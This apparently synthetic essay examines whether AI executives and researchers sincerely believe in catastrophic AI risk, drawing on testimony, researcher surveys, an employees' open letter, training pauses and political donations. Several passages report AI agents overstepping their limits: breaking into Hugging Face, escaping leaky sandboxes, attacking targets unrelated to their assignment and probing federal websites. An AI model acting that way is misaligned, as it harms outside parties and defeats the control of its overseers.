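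The full exchange in *Transcript: Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) is a little less damning than the headline. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" system would be, which invited only one answer. When another senator asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said it was not and that some policy was good. He said he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned more about how the world works.

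His position in 2023 was also narrower than it sounded. In May he told the software company Humanloop that he wanted rules for future models and thought it would be a big mistake to regulate existing ones. Humanloop later removed its account of the conversation at OpenAI's request. In November he said that heavy regulation probably wouldn't be necessary "for the next couple of generations". By May 2025 OpenAI had released several much stronger models, so by his own timetable the case for licensing should have been getting stronger, but he was now calling something very like it a disaster.

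New evidence therefore doesn't explain the reversal well. Chatbots may have proved safer than expected between 2023 and 2025, but Altman had never wanted to license those. Politics and business explain it better. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* (2025), Mowshowitz guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The senators of 2023 mostly wanted to know how to control AI, while those of 2025, under a new president, wanted to know how to build it faster. OpenAI had also gained hundreds of millions of users and a data centre that a licensing agency could have left idle. Because the political mood and the company's interests changed in the same direction, we can't tell from his testimony which mattered more, or whether he believed what he said either time.

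Altman may have tailored his remarks to his audience from the start. Musk alleged, in a lawsuit he later dropped, that Altman had emailed him in 2015 to say they would "aggressively support all regulation". Musk was afraid of AI and about to become one of OpenAI's main donors. The promise also required no sacrifice at the time, because OpenAI had no products to regulate.

Altman defended safety rules to the senators in 2025 by comparing AI to air travel, where passengers trust that someone else has done the safety testing. Passengers can trust a new airliner partly because regulators must approve the design before it carries anyone. Altman had just rejected that kind of system for AI, which made the comparison odd.

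### Human-level AI and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave Altman a more specific interest. According to an October 2024 *New York Times* report that Lovely cites, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI's board could decide when that had happened. OpenAI's executives saw the clause as a way to get a better deal. Two months later Altman said that general intelligence would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", an outcome that would have suited OpenAI.

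But he also said in that interview that many of the safety concerns belonged to a later stage, the long progression from general intelligence to superintelligence. He put the danger at the same stage in November 2026, when, Faisal reports, he and Brockman were arguing that an AI vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned. So the 2024 remark may have been both convenient and sincere.

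### Altman's return to warnings

Altman showed no obvious change of mind when he spoke to reporters in early September 2026. He criticised "doomerism" that people use to gain power or impose a worldview, and he called OpenAI "the pragmatic centrists" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). He also said that cooperation with government safety institutes would become more important as models improved. Within two weeks he had agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development.

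OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and before he gave the interview, Altman knew the capabilities of Astra, the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for its hacking abilities. The main evidence about the technology therefore came before both statements. Between the two statements, Coxon's resignation post spread around the world and Amodei published his essay. This suggests that Altman spoke more strongly because the subject had become popular, or because a rival had made it safer to do so. Perhaps he had been thinking about the incident since July and Amodei's essay persuaded him.

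Altman's warnings have returned more fully than his support for licensing. In June 2026 he was still asking Congress to fund tests without requiring approval before release, which The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes as consistent with OpenAI's earlier positions. In 2023 he had wanted an agency that could stop OpenAI without its consent. The limits that he and Brockman proposed in November would instead come from an agreement among the labs, which would leave OpenAI with far more control over its own business. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason to keep building AI as well as a reason to limit it, so the warning doesn't commit the company to stop building AI.

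### Zuckerberg and the move towards closed models

Zuckerberg also compared AI to aircraft, but his lesson was the opposite of Altman's. In a 2016 interview, he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" and imagined someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. He said people built planes first and dealt with safety afterwards, and that if they had begun with safety, nobody would have built one. He expected machines to serve people by default "unless we really mess something up". But flying became safe because people were left to investigate the accidents, so the comparison doesn't apply to an accident that nobody can recover from.

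His interests changed when Meta, after years of releasing open-weight models, moved towards keeping its strongest ones closed. A company with closed models no longer needs the public to believe that releasing them is harmless. It may benefit from some talk of danger, because that gives it a respectable reason to keep its work private. If Meta's interest in open weights explained his calm about the risks, he should have become more willing to discuss them around the time Meta's plans changed.

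Mark Zuckerberg's stated views changed somewhat. A year after his letter praising open models, when Meta was spending heavily on a new superintelligence laboratory, he said that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. The change is consistent with his account of the risk following his business interests, but also with a reasonable response to better models, since his reassurance in April 2024 had covered only the following year.

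His views on catastrophic risk as a whole, though, have changed much less. In September 2026 he still opposed a collective slowdown and still thought companies had enough incentive to be careful. Meta's commitment to open weights can't be the only reason for that position, because he held it after the commitment ended. Meta's advertising business and its place behind the leading labs didn't change when its release policy did, so either could have sustained his opposition, as could a belief he already held in 2016.

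### LeCun after Meta

LeCun is a clearer test case because he left Meta at the end of 2025. In an interview *Fortune* published on 1 October 2026, he said he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He had dismissed the danger in much the same way while Meta employed him, so he probably wasn't just repeating his employer's position then.

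LeCun's new job also gives him a reason to doubt the danger, however. He has long argued that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and his new company, AMI Labs, which Alexander values at $3 billion, is a bet that world models will succeed where they fail. If language models were close to outwitting everyone, AMI's investors would have backed the wrong technology. Even if LeCun's interests shaped his view, we would therefore expect it to stay the same after he left Meta. He had also been out of Meta for less than a year, which is not long to change one's mind about something so important.

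LeCun's reasons have changed more than his conclusion. At the dinner where Zuckerberg tried to calm Musk, soon after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, LeCun and other guests from Facebook argued that neural networks were a long way from superintelligence. They said DeepMind's systems could win simple video games but were useless at anything else. That was a fair description of the systems at the time, but it is no longer true of the best ones. LeCun now blames bad engineering for the rogue agents. He told *Fortune* that the "sandboxes" that should have isolated them from the outside world were leaky, and that the incidents were "totally preventable".

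Someone who keeps a conclusion after the original reasons for it no longer hold may be engaged in motivated reasoning. LeCun may also have had several good reasons all along, and his new one deserves an answer. Better sandboxes probably would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. But he also said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", although they had attacked targets unrelated to their assignment. If he meant that the agents were pursuing the score their designers had set for them, he was describing the problem in Amodei's 2016 paper. In that case, the two men would agree about what went wrong but disagree about whether engineers can keep containing the problem as agents improve.

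LeCun will face a harder test if AMI's world models work. He would then have no commercial reason to belittle the potentially dangerous technology, and a new reason to call it safe.

### Hinton and Google

Hinton's views changed before he left Google, which bought his small company in 2013 and employed him for the next ten years. He was already worried about AI in 2015. That year, in a conversation *The New Yorker* reported, he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070 and that he thought governments would use it to terrorise people. He continued his research because he found the prospect of discovery "too sweet".

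Hinton resigned from Google in the spring of 2023 and told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how it affected Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. Alexander quotes him as putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Alexander also counts him among the experts with no ties to a major AI company, but Hinton was still employed by Google when he became alarmed.

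His alarm led him to leave Google, so leaving can't have caused it. His salary didn't prevent the alarm, but it may have kept him quiet, since he has said he weighed Google's interests while he worked there. His experience suggests that a job can affect what people say more than what they believe. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also come out in the six months before he resigned, which is consistent with advances in the technology causing his alarm.

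A single resignation is limited evidence. Hinton was 75 and could easily afford to retire, so he gave up less than a younger researcher would have. He has since become famous for his warnings, so he has a reputation to protect if he ever has doubts.

Even so, Hinton is a useful comparison for Altman. Both men saw the same public models in 2023. Hinton became more alarmed and stayed that way, while Altman was saying by November that humanity would probably be fine. They may have interpreted the evidence differently, and Altman also knew what OpenAI was building. But their interests differed too, because Altman was running a company that was growing extremely fast and Hinton had just retired.

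## Do people with no stake in an AI company see the risk differently?

University researchers follow the same technology as AI executives, but most would not become much richer or poorer if governments slowed it down. If money mainly explains the executives' warnings, these researchers should be much less worried than people at the companies that warn. They should be more worried than people who sell chips or advertising if money mainly explains the denials. The comparison is imperfect because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to join a lab, which could make its staff more worried than a university's even if owning shares had not influenced anyone's judgement.

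Surveys have found that many people outside the AI companies worry about catastrophic risk and many doubt it. They haven't found that industry researchers are more worried than academics, but they provide little evidence about the frontier labs.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The 2024 survey, announced as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, covered people who had published at leading AI venues. Alexander reports that most of them were academics with no company affiliation. According to him, over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

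Grace explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the very similar 2023 survey as her example. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published at any of five large conferences or in one journal. It paid people to take part and told them only that the survey concerned "the future of AI progress". About 15% responded, or 2,778 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

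In both 2016 and 2023, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. In 2016 Anthropic did not exist and OpenAI had nothing to sell, so the labs' marketing can't have caused the concern that researchers reported that year.

### How much the wording matters

Each respondent in 2023 saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. The median answer was 5% when the question was about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment, with or without a 100-year limit. It was 10% when Grace and colleagues asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. These medians are inconsistent, because extinction from losing control of advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Different people answered each version, so no individual was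 inconsistent, but the group's figures evidently depend on which scenario the question brings to mind.

Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts treats this as evidence that the result did not come from people who were already very worried about AI, and it is good evidence of that. It also suggests that many respondents chose 5% to mean "unlikely but possible".

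Another survey, from the summer of 2024, seems to point the other way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with catastrophic risk. Of the 4,260 researchers in the sample, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

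Both surveys could be right. A researcher might give extinction a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But someone who had thought hard about that chance would probably name extinction first, so the 3% is a reason to suspect that many of the probabilities in Grace's surveys are not firmly held. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such probabilities, because the question treats researchers as forecasters with special knowledge and hides their uncertainty.

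### Who answers

People who care about a subject are more likely to fill in a survey about it, and this can have a large effect on the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate of around 50%, compared with 5% for the researchers Grace surveyed, who answered nearly the same question.

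Grace kept the invitation vague to avoid this, but some sceptics declined to take part after seeing the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was one of them. If half of those who responded gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, but only a quarter of the other 85% would have, the true share would be 29% rather than half. Even if everyone who didn't respond to the 2023 survey thought the danger was negligible, about 1,000 of the 20,000 researchers would still have put the chance of extinction at 10% or more.

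The rival survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, has a bigger problem with non-response. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed were 4.3% of the 99,516 they invited.

### Familiarity with safety arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied why some experts are worried and others are calm. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, so some must have believed both.

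The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with the vocabulary of AI safety. 63% of the experts had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field concludes that explaining such concepts would help people communicate about safety.

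People who already fear AI have more reason to read about it, and those who find the subject silly soon stop. Sceptics might still worry more if they knew the arguments, but a link between knowledge and worry doesn't settle whether the danger is real, just as theology experts probably being more religious than average doesn't settle whether God exists. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, where they would have learned these terms. They have a stake too, because their careers depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

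### What academics have to gain

Academics have interests too. A professor may depend on a company for grants or computing time, advise it for a fee, own part of a start-up, or hope that it will hire their students. Most of these ties would give the professor a reason to play down the risk, at least if the company opposes regulation, while a grant for safety research gives them a reason to emphasise it. Some people work for a university and a company at the same time, as LeCun did at New York University and Meta.

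Reputation matters even to researchers with no outside income. Someone who has spent 20 years on neural networks would rather not conclude that they threaten humanity, and someone who studies algorithmic discrimination may resent the attention that extinction gets. Yoshua Bengio built his career on neural networks, yet Alexander quotes him as saying in 2023 that he "regretted his life's work". Like Hinton, he has since become well known for his warnings and would find it awkward to withdraw them.

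These interests are usually much smaller than a founder's shares and could bias answers in different directions, so they are unlikely to explain why so many academics report some concern, although they may not cancel out exactly. A majority of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities. Future surveys could ask respondents to declare their funding, as medical journals ask authors to, and compare the answers of people with and without company funding.

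The organisations that run surveys have views too. AI Impacts specialises in the long-term risks of AI. Grace replies that she has little reason to please funders because funding for this work has been easy to find, and that much of the money goes on paying respondents to reduce bias. O'Donovan's team, part of a university department that studies how society governs technology, would like policymakers to concentrate on present harms. Both teams got results that suited them, partly because they asked very different questions.

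### Surveys from 2026

More recent surveys have found a good deal of concern, although none cleanly compares outsiders with company staff. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). MIT Sloan says the experts rated catastrophic risks far above the levels usually considered tolerable under safety standards. But they were specialists in AI risk, and their opinions were not independent because this was a Delphi study, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing how others answered.

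The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed another group of outsiders, 111 national security practitioners. Its report, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, says that 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to keep America's lead. That level could be 1% for one person and 30% for another. They answered before the summer's loss-of-control incidents. However, *AI and the Future of National Security* acknowledges that the project's backers included the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause.

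In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could favour this policy out of concern about jobs or cyberattacks, without expecting a catastrophe.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September, four days after Amodei's first essay, when the public had also heard the AI executives' warnings. Agreement from people who have just heard those warnings is weak corroboration, so the 2016 survey is more useful than the latest poll, even though AI has changed so much since 2016.

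### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the frontier labs published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that if AI takes over AI research, progress could outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing that progress. Willison notes that the letter had 1,324 signatures within a few days.

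The signatories made a mild request for help building tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argued a week later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, that the government could already impose a slowdown with almost no preparation. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

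Most of these employees probably own shares in the companies they might slow down, but signing cost them very little. Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares and a slowdown would cut their value by 20%, or $400,000. If one more signature raises the chance of a slowdown by one in 100,000, the expected loss is $4. If critics are right that pacing would protect the leading labs and raise their value, the expected gain is equally tiny. Money therefore gives an ordinary employee almost no reason to sign or to refuse. A chief executive is in a very different position, because an essay by Amodei can influence legislation, investors and rival labs.

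Employees still have reasons to please their colleagues and managers. Amodei signed, as did several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so a junior employee at Anthropic was unlikely to displease management by signing. The signatures from Meta are more informative, since Zuckerberg rejected a collective slowdown two months later. The anonymous signatures are also more informative, because they couldn't have brought the signers public recognition. They made up 267 of the first 1,134, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

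The letter can't show what most employees think. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) gives a count from the evening of 28 July, which uses LinkedIn to estimate the size of each company's staff:

| Company | Signatures | Estimated staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

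The staff figures probably include many people in sales, law and other work outside research, so the share of researchers who signed may be higher. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen the letter. Anthropic's lead fits selection in who works there, but it also fits the theory that Anthropic has the most to gain from pacing. The letter may also have spread faster there.

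Altman was talking about pacing that July as well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He can't have taken the idea from Amodei's essay, which came out six weeks later.

### Are company staff more worried than outsiders?

Alexander claims that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who never worked at one. The surveys support him for industry in general. In 2023, industry and academic researchers both gave median estimates of at least 5%. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. On Field's five-point scale, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks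 are overstated (3.57 against 3.27), but fewer than 20 respondents were from industry, so the difference could easily be chance.

But most people who do AI research in industry don't work at a frontier lab. If 25 of 500 industry respondents came from Anthropic and all 25 rated the risk very high, the industry median would barely move. Testing Alexander's claim properly would require asking random samples of frontier lab staff and academics the same question.

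Individual statements from the labs are a poor substitute. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Over half of the 2024 respondents gave a similar figure. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also says more than 10%, but Common Dreams reports that he means within the next decade, which is considerably more alarming than the same figure with no time limit. Both men work on safety and chose to speak publicly, so their colleagues may well be less worried. Alexander also lists people who left AI companies to warn about the danger, but they left because they were worried, so their views don't show what employees in general think.

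The surveys are strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger to sell their products, because many researchers with no product to sell take it seriously. They also show that people can doubt the danger without having a chip or advertising business to protect. But they don't show whether any particular executive is sincere. An executive who privately thought the risk was negligible could still warn investors of a 10% chance of extinction and cite hundreds of sincere academics in support.

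## Which actions and private records reveal what executives believe?

The sacrifices executives make for their stated beliefs, and what they say when they don't expect the public to hear, are better evidence of their sincerity than surveys of academics. Those surveys can't show whether Amodei, Huang or any other executive means what they say.

### When an action shows belief

An action is a costly signal of a belief if it is worth taking only for someone who holds that belief. The economist Michael Spence worked out the idea in 1973 for job applicants. Employers can infer something about applicants' ability from their degrees if less able people find studying harder.

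Suppose delaying a model costs an AI company $500 million in lost sales and brings it $300 million in goodwill from customers, recruits and lawmakers. If the company fears a catastrophe and values the lower risk at $250 million, the delay brings total benefits of $550 million, so it delays. A second company that places no value on the lower risk would lose $200 million by delaying, so it releases the model without delay.

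The goodwill has to exceed the sincere company's net cost and fall short of the insincere company's, which here means between $250 million and $500 million. Outside that range, both companies make the same choice:

| Goodwill from a delay | Company that values the lower risk at $250 million | Company that values it at nothing |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Would lose $50 million; carries on | Would lose $300 million; carries on |
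| $300 million | Gains $50 million; delays | Would lose $200 million; carries on |
| $600 million | Gains $350 million; delays | Gains $100 million; delays |

Even in the middle row, a delay shows only that the company puts a high value on reducing some risk, which may be a lawsuit or theft rather than human extinction. Carrying on is even weaker evidence, because a company that fears catastrophe but expects its rivals to continue may think its own delay would barely reduce the danger, and so place almost no value on delaying.

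### Anthropic's delay, waiting period and evaluators

On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which moved the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model from November to January. Anthropic was earning about $81 billion a year by the end of October. If the new model raises sales by 10% and arrives six weeks late, the delay will cost Anthropic about $930 million in revenue.

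The delay could also cost Anthropic much less. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would now use its computers for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought an insider would expose a fake delay. The shares rose that day, which suggests that investors didn't see a great sacrifice, though the rise may have had other causes.

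Amodei said that no security incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay and that the company would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If no incident prompted it, the delay is better evidence of belief than a pause that follows an accident. But one of its two main purposes was to protect the model's weights from theft, and any company would want to protect such a valuable asset.

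The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve the next one is a much weaker signal. It is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei gives for a law, and safety and security staff can use the model in the meantime. A company that cared only about its reputation might well accept such a short wait. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them when they become expensive.

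Parekh also lists a less noticed step. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. Such researchers are scarce, so the loss to the capability teams is probably much larger than their salaries. Many people would also know if the moves hadn't happened. However, some of the work would have been worth doing for commercial reasons. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

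Anthropic has started working with the embedded evaluators it promised in September. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) points out that Altman made the same promise within hours, so the promise revealed little and didn't distinguish the two companies. Admitting the evaluators is a bigger step, since they may find something embarrassing. The public mostly has Amodei's word that the training delay and the 14-day wait took place, but if the evaluators are free to publish, they could confirm whether both happened.

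### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down three months before Anthropic did. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also started monitoring its riskiest training and testing more closely, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of that work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass this cost on to customers.

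OpenAI cited "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts estimated that it spent $4 million to $15 million on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Even the higher figure is only about 0.2% of the $6.7 billion OpenAI earned in the second quarter. The idle training runs probably cost more. The monitoring may be the best evidence of the three, because OpenAI has to keep paying for it after the news coverage ends.

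The obvious alternative explanation is that OpenAI had no choice. Its agents had just attacked another company, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and new laws. A less flattering explanation is that the training run had gone badly and OpenAI used safety as an excuse. According to the Chinese business report *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), some readers of OpenAI's announcement wondered whether labs would start doing this, since outsiders can't tell a failed run from a real safety pause. OpenAI's investors were already disappointed. The company's revenue had grown by 18% in a quarter, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. That gave Altman a reason to want an excuse, but it also made any real delay more painful.

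KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. Three days later, the day before the White House lunch, it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

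Concern for its reputation alone would have given OpenAI good reason to make both announcements that week. But it was also giving up sales of a model it had already trained, which suggests that its leaders took their agents' misbehaviour seriously, though not that they expected a catastrophe.

In August, Anthropic responded to OpenAI's pause by saying that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company using fear to slow its competitors would probably have welcomed the pause and called for more. Anthropic instead advertised its own models as safer, as companies normally do when a rival has an accident.

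### The sales Anthropic says it gave up

Amodei has been more specific about the revenue he says Anthropic sacrificed. In October Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, published a list of nine ways he thought Anthropic's recent conduct fell short of its principles. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply, which lists choices he says helped safety and hurt the business. They include support for California's SB 53, strict filters on biological questions, the delayed release of Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, a dispute with the Pentagon, and a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund.

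Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the easiest item on the list for outsiders to verify, because the government was the opponent. It arose from Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, including their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute shows that Anthropic's leaders will lose business over a principle, but that principle had little to do with catastrophic risk as defined here.

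Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is his own, and the China policy may also have helped Anthropic by keeping some competitors from copying Claude's abilities.

Anthropic's biological filters are the most relevant sacrifice because they address a risk of mass death. Amodei says the company adopted them after trials showed worrying results about how much its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and that it has blocked possible attempts. Customers can confirm that the filters exist when Claude refuses a harmless question about biology. These refusals win little goodwill from scientists, so Anthropic probably loses more from the filters than it gains in reputation. Fear of being sued after an attack could also explain them.

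Mowshowitz accepts that the items on Amodei's list were expensive and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he believes that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of these sacrifices, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. If he is right, Anthropic deserves less credit for those.

### Carrying on and going public

Calvin lists actions that point the other way, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing.

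More seriously, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs before building more capable models, dropped the commitment to slow down or stop, even if competitors didn't, if Anthropic couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. A promise made in advance is a stronger signal than a delay announced afterwards, because the company doesn't yet know how much keeping it will cost. Anthropic withdrew this one as it was becoming expensive to keep. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

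Anthropic told investors much the same thing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own and that its central business plan is to "close the loop" by using AI to improve AI. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Amodei tells legislators that the law should prevent full recursive self-improvement, which conflicts with the plan he gave investors unless a law eventually restrains every developer.

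Karpf's complaint that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone the stock market listing also looks stronger after the filing. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year, so it could have waited a few months. But it had committed to about $800 billion of computing, six times its cash. The founders will keep control through a special class of share, so they will find it hard to blame shareholders if Anthropic races ahead.

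A sincere person could still do all this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Amodei might see an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. On those numbers, leaving the race would double the chance of a bad outcome, from 20% to 40%. But an executive who wanted only money and status would also stay in the race, and would find this argument very convenient, so staying in is weak evidence of whether Amodei is sincere.

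Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who posts as So8res, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He complains that when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". This is a fair criticism of his candour, but his evasion counts against the charge of hype, because an executive who sold AI by frightening people would be unlikely to pass up that question.

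### What a sceptic could risk

To prove their sincerity, executives who doubt the danger would have to accept a commitment that is expensive only if they are wrong, such as full liability for any catastrophe their models cause. Slowing down would not show that they doubt the danger.

Suppose the harm would be $1 trillion. A company that put the chance at one in a million each year would expect to pay $1 million a year, a negligible amount for Meta or Nvidia. At one in a hundred, the expected cost would be $10 billion a year. A chief executive who thinks the chance is practically zero should therefore be willing to accept the liability in return for a small concession, such as lighter rules on testing.

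A company's willingness to accept liability is an imperfect signal of what its executives believe. A start-up worth $2 billion can promise to pay $1 trillion but can lose only $2 billion, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. A company might also refuse liability because it fears that courts would blame it for harm others did. Meta objected to SB 1047 partly for this reason. These problems would be smaller if the liability covered only very large accidents and the company had to buy insurance, since insurers would charge more if they thought the risk was higher than the executive claimed.

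Sceptics could also make a conditional promise. Huang has advised companies to pause if they feel that AI is out of control. He could name an event that would persuade him, such as a group of agents surviving outside its lab for a month despite efforts to remove it, and promise to support a slowdown if it happens. If he is sure that it won't, he would expect never to have to act on the promise.

The test also applies to the companies that warn. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that new AI laws should not weaken existing liability and that obeying them should not protect a company from being sued. Amodei would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. This is weaker than making them pay for every catastrophe regardless of fault, but he is declining a protection that Anthropic's lawyers would presumably like. Karpf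 thinks that strictly enforced liability for hacking by AI products would make the companies slow down without anyone having to trust their leaders.

### Political spending

Donations can show what executives want from government, whatever they say in public. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a political fund on the other side, wants one light set of national rules instead of many state laws. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, and its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own funds, mostly for state elections, and in February 2026 *The New York Times* put the company's planned spending at $65 million.

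Three of these donors spent in line with their public positions. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, argued in a 2023 essay that AI would save the world and that the fear of it killing everyone was a category error. His firm invests in AI start-ups, so his donations fit both his beliefs and his financial interests, and it's impossible to tell from them which motivated him. The same is true of Meta, and also of Amodei if, as some critics think, regulation helps Anthropic.

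The sums are also too small to reveal much about how strongly anyone feels. By October, Anthropic was bringing in $20 million of revenue in a little over two hours.

Brockman's case is more revealing, because his donations to Leading the Future are hard to reconcile with the limits on superintelligence that he and Altman proposed in November. One of the first politicians the group set out to defeat was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on catastrophic harm from AI. Brockman may think that such limits should be national or international, and he may have become more worried since he first donated. His next donations will be better evidence of what he believes than the November post.

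### The Exxon forecasts

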